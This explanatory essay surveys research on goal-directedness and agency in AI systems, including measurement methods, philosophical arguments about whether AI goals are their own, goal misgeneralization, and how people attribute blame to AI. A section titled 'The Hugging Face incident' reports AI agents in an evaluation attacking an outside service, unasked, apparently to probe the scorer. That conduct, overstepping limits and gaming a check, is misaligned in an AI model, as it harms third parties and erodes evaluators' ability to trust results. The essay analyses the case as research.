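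MacDermott and colleagues also ran experiments in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where wind sometimes pushes the system towards a cliff. As expected, the score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, even though they used an optimal policy each time. Many policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The policies always headed for the nearest part of the target, so the narrower goal of reaching those few squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal they were optimal for.

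This problem is worse for subgoals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, a system working towards a result next week will score at least as high for a step tomorrow if it can influence the result only through that step. Researchers can't use the score to tell which of the two the system pursues for its own sake, as they can with Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

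The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on its own text would be uninformative. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

### Frame dependence

All three proposals need the observer to choose something first, such as a list of possible goals or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid this. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency and divide it into four conditions, each of which they say depends on a prior choice:

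- An agent has a boundary, but people can draw it in different places. A stick might be part of the person holding it or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues note that by Kenton and colleagues' own account, whether a system passes this test depends on which variables the observer includes.
- An agent has a goal, but one can describe any system as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
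- An agent adapts. A fixed rule with different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a full set of such choices a reference frame. They conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that looking for goals inside a system has its own problems.

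Agency, like speed, depends on a frame but is not a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving quickly relative to the ground, but any two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, observers who agree on the variables and the utility function will calculate the same score for MacDermott and colleagues' mouse.

Some frames are much more useful for prediction than others, so the claim that the choice is arbitrary is harder to defend. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be used to choose between frames. For example, assuming that a mouse wants cheese helps us predict what it will do when someone moves the cheese, but assuming that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock adds nothing to the predictions we can make from geology.

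This reply works less well for the thermostat, which can sensibly be studied alone or together with its designer, with different verdicts. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They seem to be right that every measurement of agency needs a frame, but this matters much more for borderline cases than for mice and rocks. A researcher who reports that an AI agent is goal-directed should at least specify whether she means the language model, the model with its harness, or the model with its training process.

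### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

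GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors on that test to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the tower task. Suppose that towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's real towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (16 − 15) /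 (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurement. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models, running each task 30 times at each block count (three, four and five).

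Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their small shortfall from a full score on each task may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers they were given instructions for, but no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

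The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Encouragement made only a moderate difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below its abilities.

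A low score can have other explanations. A model might not understand how the parts of a task fit together, though in the logs the models nearly always had the right general approach. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block repeatedly. Persistence can be misleading too, since the weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated a measurement for no reason. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore not much of a guide to current systems, though the method could still be used to test them.

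### Looking inside a language model

When a system takes a wrong turn, its behaviour alone cannot show whether it wasn't pursuing the goal or was mistaken about where the goal was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined tests of behaviour with an analysis of a model's internal states. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It received a text map of the whole grid at each step, so it did not have to explore or remember anything.

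On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Walls made a bigger difference than grid size: all its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

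The model was also good at subgoals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress, as they do in games. If so, this association influenced its behaviour alongside the goal in the prompt.

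Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls. The researchers then compared the model's moves with this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the model's apparent failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

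Other probes used the model's internal activity to predict its next ten moves. They predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned in text, compared with 41.5% using activity from before it reasoned and 25% for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, they predicted better using the activity from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from a wider plan towards the immediate choice.

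This evidence doesn't show that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves will match a wrong map by luck. Over all moves, the model's choices agreed less with the decoded map (82.5% on average) than with the real grid (about 87%). Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to forcing an imprecise map to place the model and the goal on single squares. Altering the model's internal activity would be a better test. In their preliminary attempts, this changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer at once and at particular points in the text, so they leave open whether the map causes the moves.

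### The active inference proposal

Wilson and colleagues propose building agents on active inference, with explicit beliefs and preferences. They also use a measure called empowerment, which is the amount of control a system has over what it will observe next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the system's action and its next observation, in bits. If a system has *k* actions with completely different results, its empowerment is log₂ *k*.

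They illustrate this with a simulated maze. A reward (cheese) is on the left or the right, and an electric shock is on the other side. The system can go left, go right or look at a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Going left or right traps it there. At the start, left and right each give an even chance of cheese or shock, so they are effectively the same action. That leaves two distinguishable options and an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the system goes left or right without looking at the cue, nothing it does afterwards makes a difference, and its empowerment is 0. If it looks at the cue first, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

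Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as intermediate, low and high agency. They argue that people can control a system with no agency only through external constraints, while controlling a system with high agency requires influencing its preferences.

The example shows why gathering information can increase control, but empowerment probably does not measure agency. A system goes from intermediate to high agency on this measure by looking at a sign, even though its preferences stay the same. A prisoner locked in a cell has very little control over what happens next, but she may still spend years planning how to reach a goal. The result also depends heavily on how the observations are labelled. Wilson and colleagues found that empowerment is already at its maximum at the start in a standard software version of the maze, which records position and other details in each observation. They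 also set the system's beliefs by hand and did not test a language model.

### Who set the goal

A high score on any of these measures does not show who set the goal. Suppose the AI agent and the human employee both move the billing system to a new database and deal equally well with every problem. MacDermott and colleagues' method would give them the same score for that goal, although the employee may only be doing it for her salary. A system that decided to move the database without being asked would also get that score. *Defining AI Agents* describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, but none of these experiments tests whether a system can form one.

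Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, not any goals the models might have acquired in training. A perfect score on their measure means that a model fully used its relevant abilities on a task someone else gave it. A lower score could reflect a lack of effort or the pursuit of some other goal that the experimenters did not set.

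## When an AI system's goals count as its own

People who call an AI system independent may mean any of four things, and a system can be independent in one of these ways without the others:

- It has autonomy, the ability to work without supervision.
- It chooses its own subgoals, the smaller goals that it pursues on the way to a goal it already has.
- It has final goals that no one else set. To set a goal for a system is to intend it to have that goal and to give it the goal by instruction, design or training.
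- It can examine its final goals and revise them.

Independent agency, or acting for goals that are the system's own, requires at least one final goal that no one else set, but others can set the rest. An employee, for example, has goals of her own even though she spends most of her working day on her manager's.

Philosophers have often asked for more, which is why the ability to revise goals is on the list. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" to mean self-government, in which a rational will gives itself the law it acts on. By this standard, a person who just follows an inclination is not autonomous, even if nobody else gave her the inclination. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) focused instead on desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt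 used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. He thought animals and very young children were wantons.

| Case | Works without supervision | Chooses subgoals | Has final goals no one else set | Can revise its final goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Yes, if it has goals at all | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, during a game | Yes, within the game | No | No |
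| Chatbot | No | Yes, within a reply | Disputed | Doubtful |
| AI agent with a week-long task | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Human employee | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this definition, the bacterium can have independent agency, while the chess engine has none despite being far more intelligent. The engine may sacrifice a pawn to open a line towards the king, a move no programmer planned, but its programmers gave it the goal of winning.

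Revision is hard to judge in systems built on language models. A chatbot can write a thoughtful argument that it ought to care less about pleasing its users without any change to its parameters. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) describes a related limitation from *The Emergent Mind*, a book by Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland. Once a conversation's window closes, the model keeps no record of what the user typed, though newer systems can save conversations elsewhere and retrieve them. An AI agent with that kind of memory could write a new goal into its notes and follow it later. This would be a revision of sorts, but the same fixed model would still determine how much the notes affected the agent's behavior.

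### An argument that AI agents are not agents

In November 2026, the academic news site The Conversation published an article, which Information Age also carried, arguing that AI agents don't deserve the name. The argument has three premises:

1. A system is an agent only if its goals are independent, meaning that no human has to stand behind them.
2. The final goals of an AI system come from the people who program and instruct it.
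3. Only living things originate goals.

The first two premises are enough to exclude present AI systems. The third explains why these systems have no goals of their own and extends the conclusion to any future system that isn't alive. The article then applies the argument to consciousness by treating a mental state as a task that a being performs for a goal, such as referring to something. If AI systems can't originate goals, they have no mental states, and so nothing in them could be conscious.

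The article accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected subgoals. It compares these to a footballer's aim of running past a defender, which is meaningless without the larger aim of scoring. Scoring, in turn, is just making a ball cross a line unless somebody wants to play football. The article claims that an AI system's subgoals likewise have no meaning apart from the aims that people gave it.

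Goddu, Noë and Thompson, quoted in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, call language models "tools, not agents" because they perform our tasks and none of their own. Suri and McClelland write that today's systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", and that the goals organising their behaviour belong largely to the designers who choose the training data and rewards. In *Machine Intentions*, Don Berkich describes the puzzle behind such views, which is how an artifact could ever act of its own accord if a design specification completely determines its purpose.

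### Whether the origin of a goal matters

The human employee is no less of an agent because moving the billing system was her manager's idea, so the first premise is plausible only as a claim about final goals. But human final goals have outside sources too. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, and parents and teachers gave them many of their values. If a goal with an outside source can't be one's own, nobody has goals of their own.

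Daniel Dennett made a version of this reply in a debate about meaning. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A road sign is about a town only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. John Searle held that human minds have original intentionality, which they don't get from anyone else, while computers have only the derived kind.

Dennett's *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) starts with a vending machine in the United States that accepts quarters. Its owner moves it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size and weight. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States but correct in Panama, where accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its internal state means must depend on what people use it for.

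Searle could agree with all this, because he never claimed that vending machines have original intentionality. Dennett's next example is harder for Searle to answer. A person wants to survive until the 25th century in a hibernation capsule, and builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots in situations that its builder can't foresee. It will need to work out most of its own goals, and it may come to act against the sleeper's interests. If its goals are still only borrowed from the sleeper, human goals could likewise be borrowed from genes, since the biologist Richard Dawkins describes human bodies as survival machines for genes. Dennett accepted this parallel and concluded that human intentionality is also derived, from natural selection, and that this doesn't make it any less real.

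Fred Dretske tried to defend the distinction by appealing to learning. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when it hears a certain tone, and the state comes to control the rat's movements because the tone has predicted food in the past. Dretske thought that this state gets its meaning from the rat's own history, whereas a part wired into a machine gets its meaning from the engineer. But this doesn't clearly exclude a language model. Training also connects a network's internal states to its behaviour because of the results they led to, though developers decide which results count as good. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against several theories of representation and argue that the models meet the main conditions of each. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on whether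 the models have these inconclusive.

Dennett's argument shows that a goal with an outside cause can still be one's own. It doesn't show that this is true when the goal also belongs to someone else, which is closer to what the Conversation article means by someone standing behind a goal. Natural selection produced the desire to eat, but it has no intentions. A person who wants to eat therefore isn't carrying out anybody's plan, whereas a programmer who gives an AI system a goal does have a plan.

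Upbringing is a better counterexample because parents have plans too. Suppose a father deliberately raises his daughter to be honest, and succeeds. By the time she is forty, her honesty is surely her own. She would keep it if he died or came to prefer that she lie, and she has had many chances to reconsider it. The test seems to be whether the goal still depends on the person who gave it. The AI agent will probably abandon the new database if the company tells it the project is over, so its goal still depends on the company. But this kind of independence can't be enough, because a thermostat will keep heating a house after its owners abandon it.

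The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that where a goal came from settles whether it is the system's own. It is more defensible as a claim that the system's goals still depend on its instructions, but testing that claim requires studying how the system behaves when those instructions change or disappear.

Some philosophical accounts of AI agency do not depend on where a system's goals came from. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternative possibilities. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what ChatGPT observably does and infer its other mental abilities from assumptions about how such abilities are connected. For example, if it answers a question, it presumably understood the question. They conclude that ChatGPT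 is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. The argument in the Conversation article runs in the opposite direction, from the lack of goals to the lack of any mental states. Readers who are more confident that ChatGPT answers questions than that answering requires a self-originated goal will prefer Cappelen and Dever's direction.

### Goals that nobody intended

The second premise, that people supply an AI system's final goals, is true of the instruction to move a billing system but less clearly true of goals a model acquires in training. Developers choose the data and the reward, but they don't write the goal into the parameters, and training may produce a different goal from the one they intended if both earn the same reward.

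In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a system to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. The system still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it was using that skill for something the researchers had not wanted. Similarly, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key even though there was no door to unlock.

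On the definition above, nobody *set* these goals, because nobody intended the system to have them. If "reach the right-hand end" is a final goal of the game-playing system, the system meets the minimal condition for independent agency by accident. One could resist this odd result by denying that the system has a goal at all, since a habit of running right may explain its behaviour just as well. One could also argue that a mistake in making a tool doesn't give the tool a purpose of its own, just as a fault that makes a clock run fast doesn't give the clock one.

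Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, takes something like the second view. He grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but holds that these are externally imposed, even when a system starts pursuing goals that conflict with what its makers want. On his account, a system's own purposes must arise together with its goal-directed behaviour, as happens in living things but not yet in AI systems.

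The football comparison has a weakness too, because subgoals can turn into final goals. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it for itself. A miser's desire for money isn't meaningless just because he has stopped planning to spend it. Kenton and colleagues' method for telling a final goal from a subgoal could help test whether the same thing happens in AI systems.

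### Whether only living things originate goals

The third premise comes from enactivism, which explains minds by starting from the activity of living bodies. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself from materials in its surroundings or die. The Conversation article holds that goals grow out of this process, beginning with simple signals that regulate food and warmth, then pain and pleasure, and eventually symbolic thought. An AI system's information processing has no such connection to the hardware it runs on. The article concludes that there is more reason to think that an ant is conscious than that an AI agent is, because the ant at least seems to care about its own life.

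Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that embodiment, as he uses the term, requires a body that depends on its environment for its continued existence. He holds that things matter to an organism because of this dependence. Bruiger compares a baseball pitcher with a pitching machine. People say that both pitch, but using the same word obscures the fact that only the pitcher has motives. He regards a tool's intelligence as borrowed from its designer or user.

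This reply fits well with Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency, which requires an agent's standard of success to come from the agent itself. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies that account to ChatGPT and concludes that it is not an autonomous agent, partly because it doesn't generate its own norms. A wrong answer may harm the user, but the chatbot keeps running exactly as before.

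An engineer could try to give a machine something to lose. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and one could say that it depends on electricity as an animal depends on food. Bruiger would reply that a robot with a flat battery is still intact, and that its parts don't maintain themselves as living cells do. These differences are real, but it isn't obvious why a system must maintain itself, or fall apart without energy, to have a goal. Suppose a robot's circuits decayed unless it kept finding materials to repair them. If that robot would care about things and an ordinary one wouldn't, enactivists need to explain why the threat of decay would make it care.

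People also care about many things that have little to do with staying alive. Some risk their lives climbing mountains, and a mathematician may spend thirty years on a theorem with no practical use. Enactivists can say that these interests grew out of bodily needs during evolution and childhood. That may well be true of how human goals began, but it doesn't show that every goal must begin the same way.

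The premise is much more convincing as a description of current AI systems than as a permanent rule, and even its defenders allow for exceptions. The Conversation article accepts that an artificial form of life might have conscious mental states. Bruiger thinks that recreating embodiment might be impossible, and that success could be unwelcome because an embodied AI would have a will of its own that its makers might not be able to control. Shea denies that having a purpose of one's own depends on organic life. He sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop such purposes, but notes that people could choose to build powerful tools instead.

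### Evidence of preferences in language models

If training can give models goals that no one set, experiments ought to be able to find them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to do this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, over and over, with many different pairs. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome *x* has a mean *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², and

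P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal means, the model should choose each one half the time. No set of utilities fits well if a model often prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Larger models were more consistent. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. Some preferences were ones no developer would have wanted, such as valuing human lives differently by nationality. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models get larger.

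The newsletter writer mvaleadvocate, in *AI Wants Things and That Freaks a Lot of People Out*, compares this kind of evidence to a monkey repeatedly choosing one fruit over another, which people accept as a preference. But the monkey gets to eat the fruit it chooses, while the model only names an outcome and nothing happens as a result. The model might answer consistently because it has learned what kinds of things people say they prefer, without having any tendency to bring those things about.

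In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the values models expressed in surveys changed considerably with the format of the questions. A forced choice between two options also gives a model no way to express indifference, so a slight leaning towards one phrase can look like a moral view.

Later work has tried to study behaviour more directly. mvaleadvocate describes a study in which models made decisions about simulated medical cases. The researchers separately measured what each model treated as likely to be true, to distinguish differences in priorities from differences in beliefs. The models' decisions revealed their priorities more reliably than their explanations of what they valued. These decisions are better evidence than answers to abstract questions, although a doctor's task already supplies a goal.

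It is also unclear whose preferences these are, since one model may answer as a cautious adviser in one conversation and as a pirate in the next. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system should need some unity of purpose before we explain it as an agent in terms of its real internal representations. Stable answers don't meet that requirement if they are connected neither to one another nor to what the system does. The evidence so far supports unintended preferences in a thin sense, but it is much weaker for unintended final goals.

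### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, although nobody had told them to. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) links the incident to wider worries about AI systems acting outside their instructions. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August 2026 that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

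The agents worked without supervision and chose subgoals that their developers had not approved. They are less likely to have had a final goal that no one else set. Finding out how a scorer works is an obvious step towards a high score, and developers train models to score well. The agents may have wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake, but either motive would have led to the same attack. An experimenter could distinguish the two motives by telling agents that their score no longer counted and watching whether they still investigated the scorer.

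On this reading, the incident is less like a rebellion but no less serious. A system can do great harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it, and the Conversation article says that a lack of real agency doesn't stop AI agents from "wreaking havoc". The incident also provides little evidence about consciousness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told Nautilus that he considers the two matters very separate, because these systems can do extraordinary things without having the beginnings of an inner life.

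### Who is responsible for what an AI agent does

The Conversation article concludes that whatever an AI agent does is really a human or a group of humans acting indirectly on the world, and that those humans are responsible for the result. On this view, it doesn't matter who chose the subgoals, because the final goal comes from people.

Most people don't seem to judge causes this way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants in Britain and the United States to read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In their first study, a user tells the system only to make money, and the system chooses hacking. The 50 participants rated how much each had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the system an average of 80.4 and the user 42.2.

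The second study compared three versions of the story, and a little over 50 people read each. In one, the user specifies both the goal of making money and the means of hacking. In another, the user gives only the goal, as in the first study. In the last, the system also chooses the goal. It decides to seek power, reasons that money would increase its influence, and hacks the accounts to get the money. Participants rated the AI system and the user separately, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

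| Average rating (AI system / user) | User sets goal and means | User sets goal, AI chooses means | AI chooses goal and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the losses | 62.2 / 82.0 | 79.5 / 50.9 | 78.1 / 48.0 |
| Deserves blame | 47.4 / 86.7 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 73.2 / 49.4 |
| Could foresee the losses | 51.9 / 81.0 | 68.9 / 42.3 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

Participants shifted much of the causality and blame from the user to the system once the system chose the means, or subgoals. Whether it also chose the final goal, on which the Conversation article's whole argument depends, made no significant further difference to how causal they judged it.

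The result is limited because all the versions concern the same crime, and finding no significant difference between two groups of this size doesn't prove that there is none. Participants may also have reacted to the fact that hacking is illegal while asking for money is not. Carro and Lagnado found that about a quarter of the explanations in the first study mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

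Participants did not treat the AI system just like a person, either. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out, participants consistently judged the human more causal than an AI that had done the same thing. Adding the developer to the story gave some support to the idea that people act through machines. Participants judged the developer highly causal and the user less causal than before, but their ratings of the AI didn't fall.

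The experiment measured whom people hold responsible, so it does not refute the Conversation article's claim about who *is* responsible. It does suggest that a company could benefit from public intuition by describing its product as an agent that made its own decisions.

Solum (2026), in *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, reports the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh's argument that "AI agent" is a technological label, not an accurate legal one. In the common law, an agent agrees to act for someone else and takes on duties to that person. AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility in their own right. Legal personality doesn't require being alive or originating goals. A court can order a corporation to pay damages even though the corporation isn't alive and its founders wrote down its purposes.

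## AGI as a general ability to learn and reach goals

Some researchers define general intelligence as an ability to learn or reach goals, rather than by jobs or a list of human abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for how well a system reaches goals across every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Both definitions assume that the system has a goal, but someone else can set it.

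### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks people against each other. They compared many informal definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that definition mathematically.

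At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written *π*, is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, *μ*, is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an intelligent player would notice this and change her guess to two.

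When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long the game lasts. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, earns an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second overtakes it after 640. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit, so they included only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, however long the game lasts. How much early success matters then depends on the environment.

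The agent's score combines its results in all these environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

- Υ(*π*), with the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment *μ*.
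- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If there were only two environments, of complexity 2 and 5, their weights would be 2^(−2) = 1/4 and 2^(−5) = 1/32, so the simpler one would count eight times as much.

| | Reward in the simple environment (weight 1/4) | Reward in the complex environment (weight 1/32) | Score |
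|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 ≈ 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 + 0.031 ≈ 0.156 |

Agent B has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.5, but Agent A has the higher score because a perfect result in the complex environment is worth no more than an extra 0.125 of reward in the simple one. In the full sum, complex environments far outnumber simple ones, but the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so here too a limited number of fairly simple environments largely determines the score.

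A simple environment can still be difficult. A program that played perfect chess by searching every possible game would be quite short, though no real computer could finish running it. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests also rely on this principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will sometimes fail. If a man hands over a $10 note each time a player says "yes", the intelligent choice in the 13th round is to say "yes" again, even if he secretly plans to shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent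 player might say "no" and survive by luck, but such luck rarely helps across many environments, which is one reason to average over them.

### Where the goal comes from

Legg and Hutter needed a goal in the definition because intelligence without one would be unobservable and, in their view, of no practical consequence. They considered building a particular goal into each agent, but this would have limited the agent to that goal. They also couldn't rely on telling each agent its goal, because some agents might not understand the instruction. They settled on using reward, the way a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. The agent's goal is always the same in the narrow sense of getting as much reward as possible, but it varies in a broader sense because each environment determines what earns the reward.

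The formula gives a score to anything with inputs and outputs, so its notion of an agent is as broad as Russell and Norvig's textbook definition. A thermostat would do well in the few environments that reward heating a cold room. But a high score requires behaviour that reliably brings about reward in very different circumstances. Such behaviour is goal-directed, but it isn't independent agency, because the reward comes from outside the system. Having a final goal of its own could even lower a system's score, since the formula would rate a brilliant system as hardly intelligent if it ignored the reward and spent its time on number theory.

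The chess engine shows why breadth matters. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They also joke that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The human employee would presumably score higher than either the chess engine or bacteria, but only if she cared about the reward.

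### Objections to universal intelligence

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get ever closer to the true value, but in general we can't know how close it is.

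Legg and Veness responded with a practical approximation that uses a sample of random programs in place of the infinite set of environments. If someone writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular 5-bit program has a 1/32 chance of coming up, which is the weight of an environment of complexity 5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a related proposal, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, as a test of how agents adapt to automatically generated environments, designed for agents of very different speeds and abilities. In any case, a definition can be sound even if nobody can calculate the answer, as with the average height of everyone who has ever lived.

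A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formula uses a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes this language. On another machine, the two environments in the example above might swap complexities. Agent A would then score 0.9/32 + 0.1/4, or about 0.053, and B would score 0.5/32 + 1/4, or about 0.266. The formula would rate B about five times as intelligent as A, although neither agent had changed.

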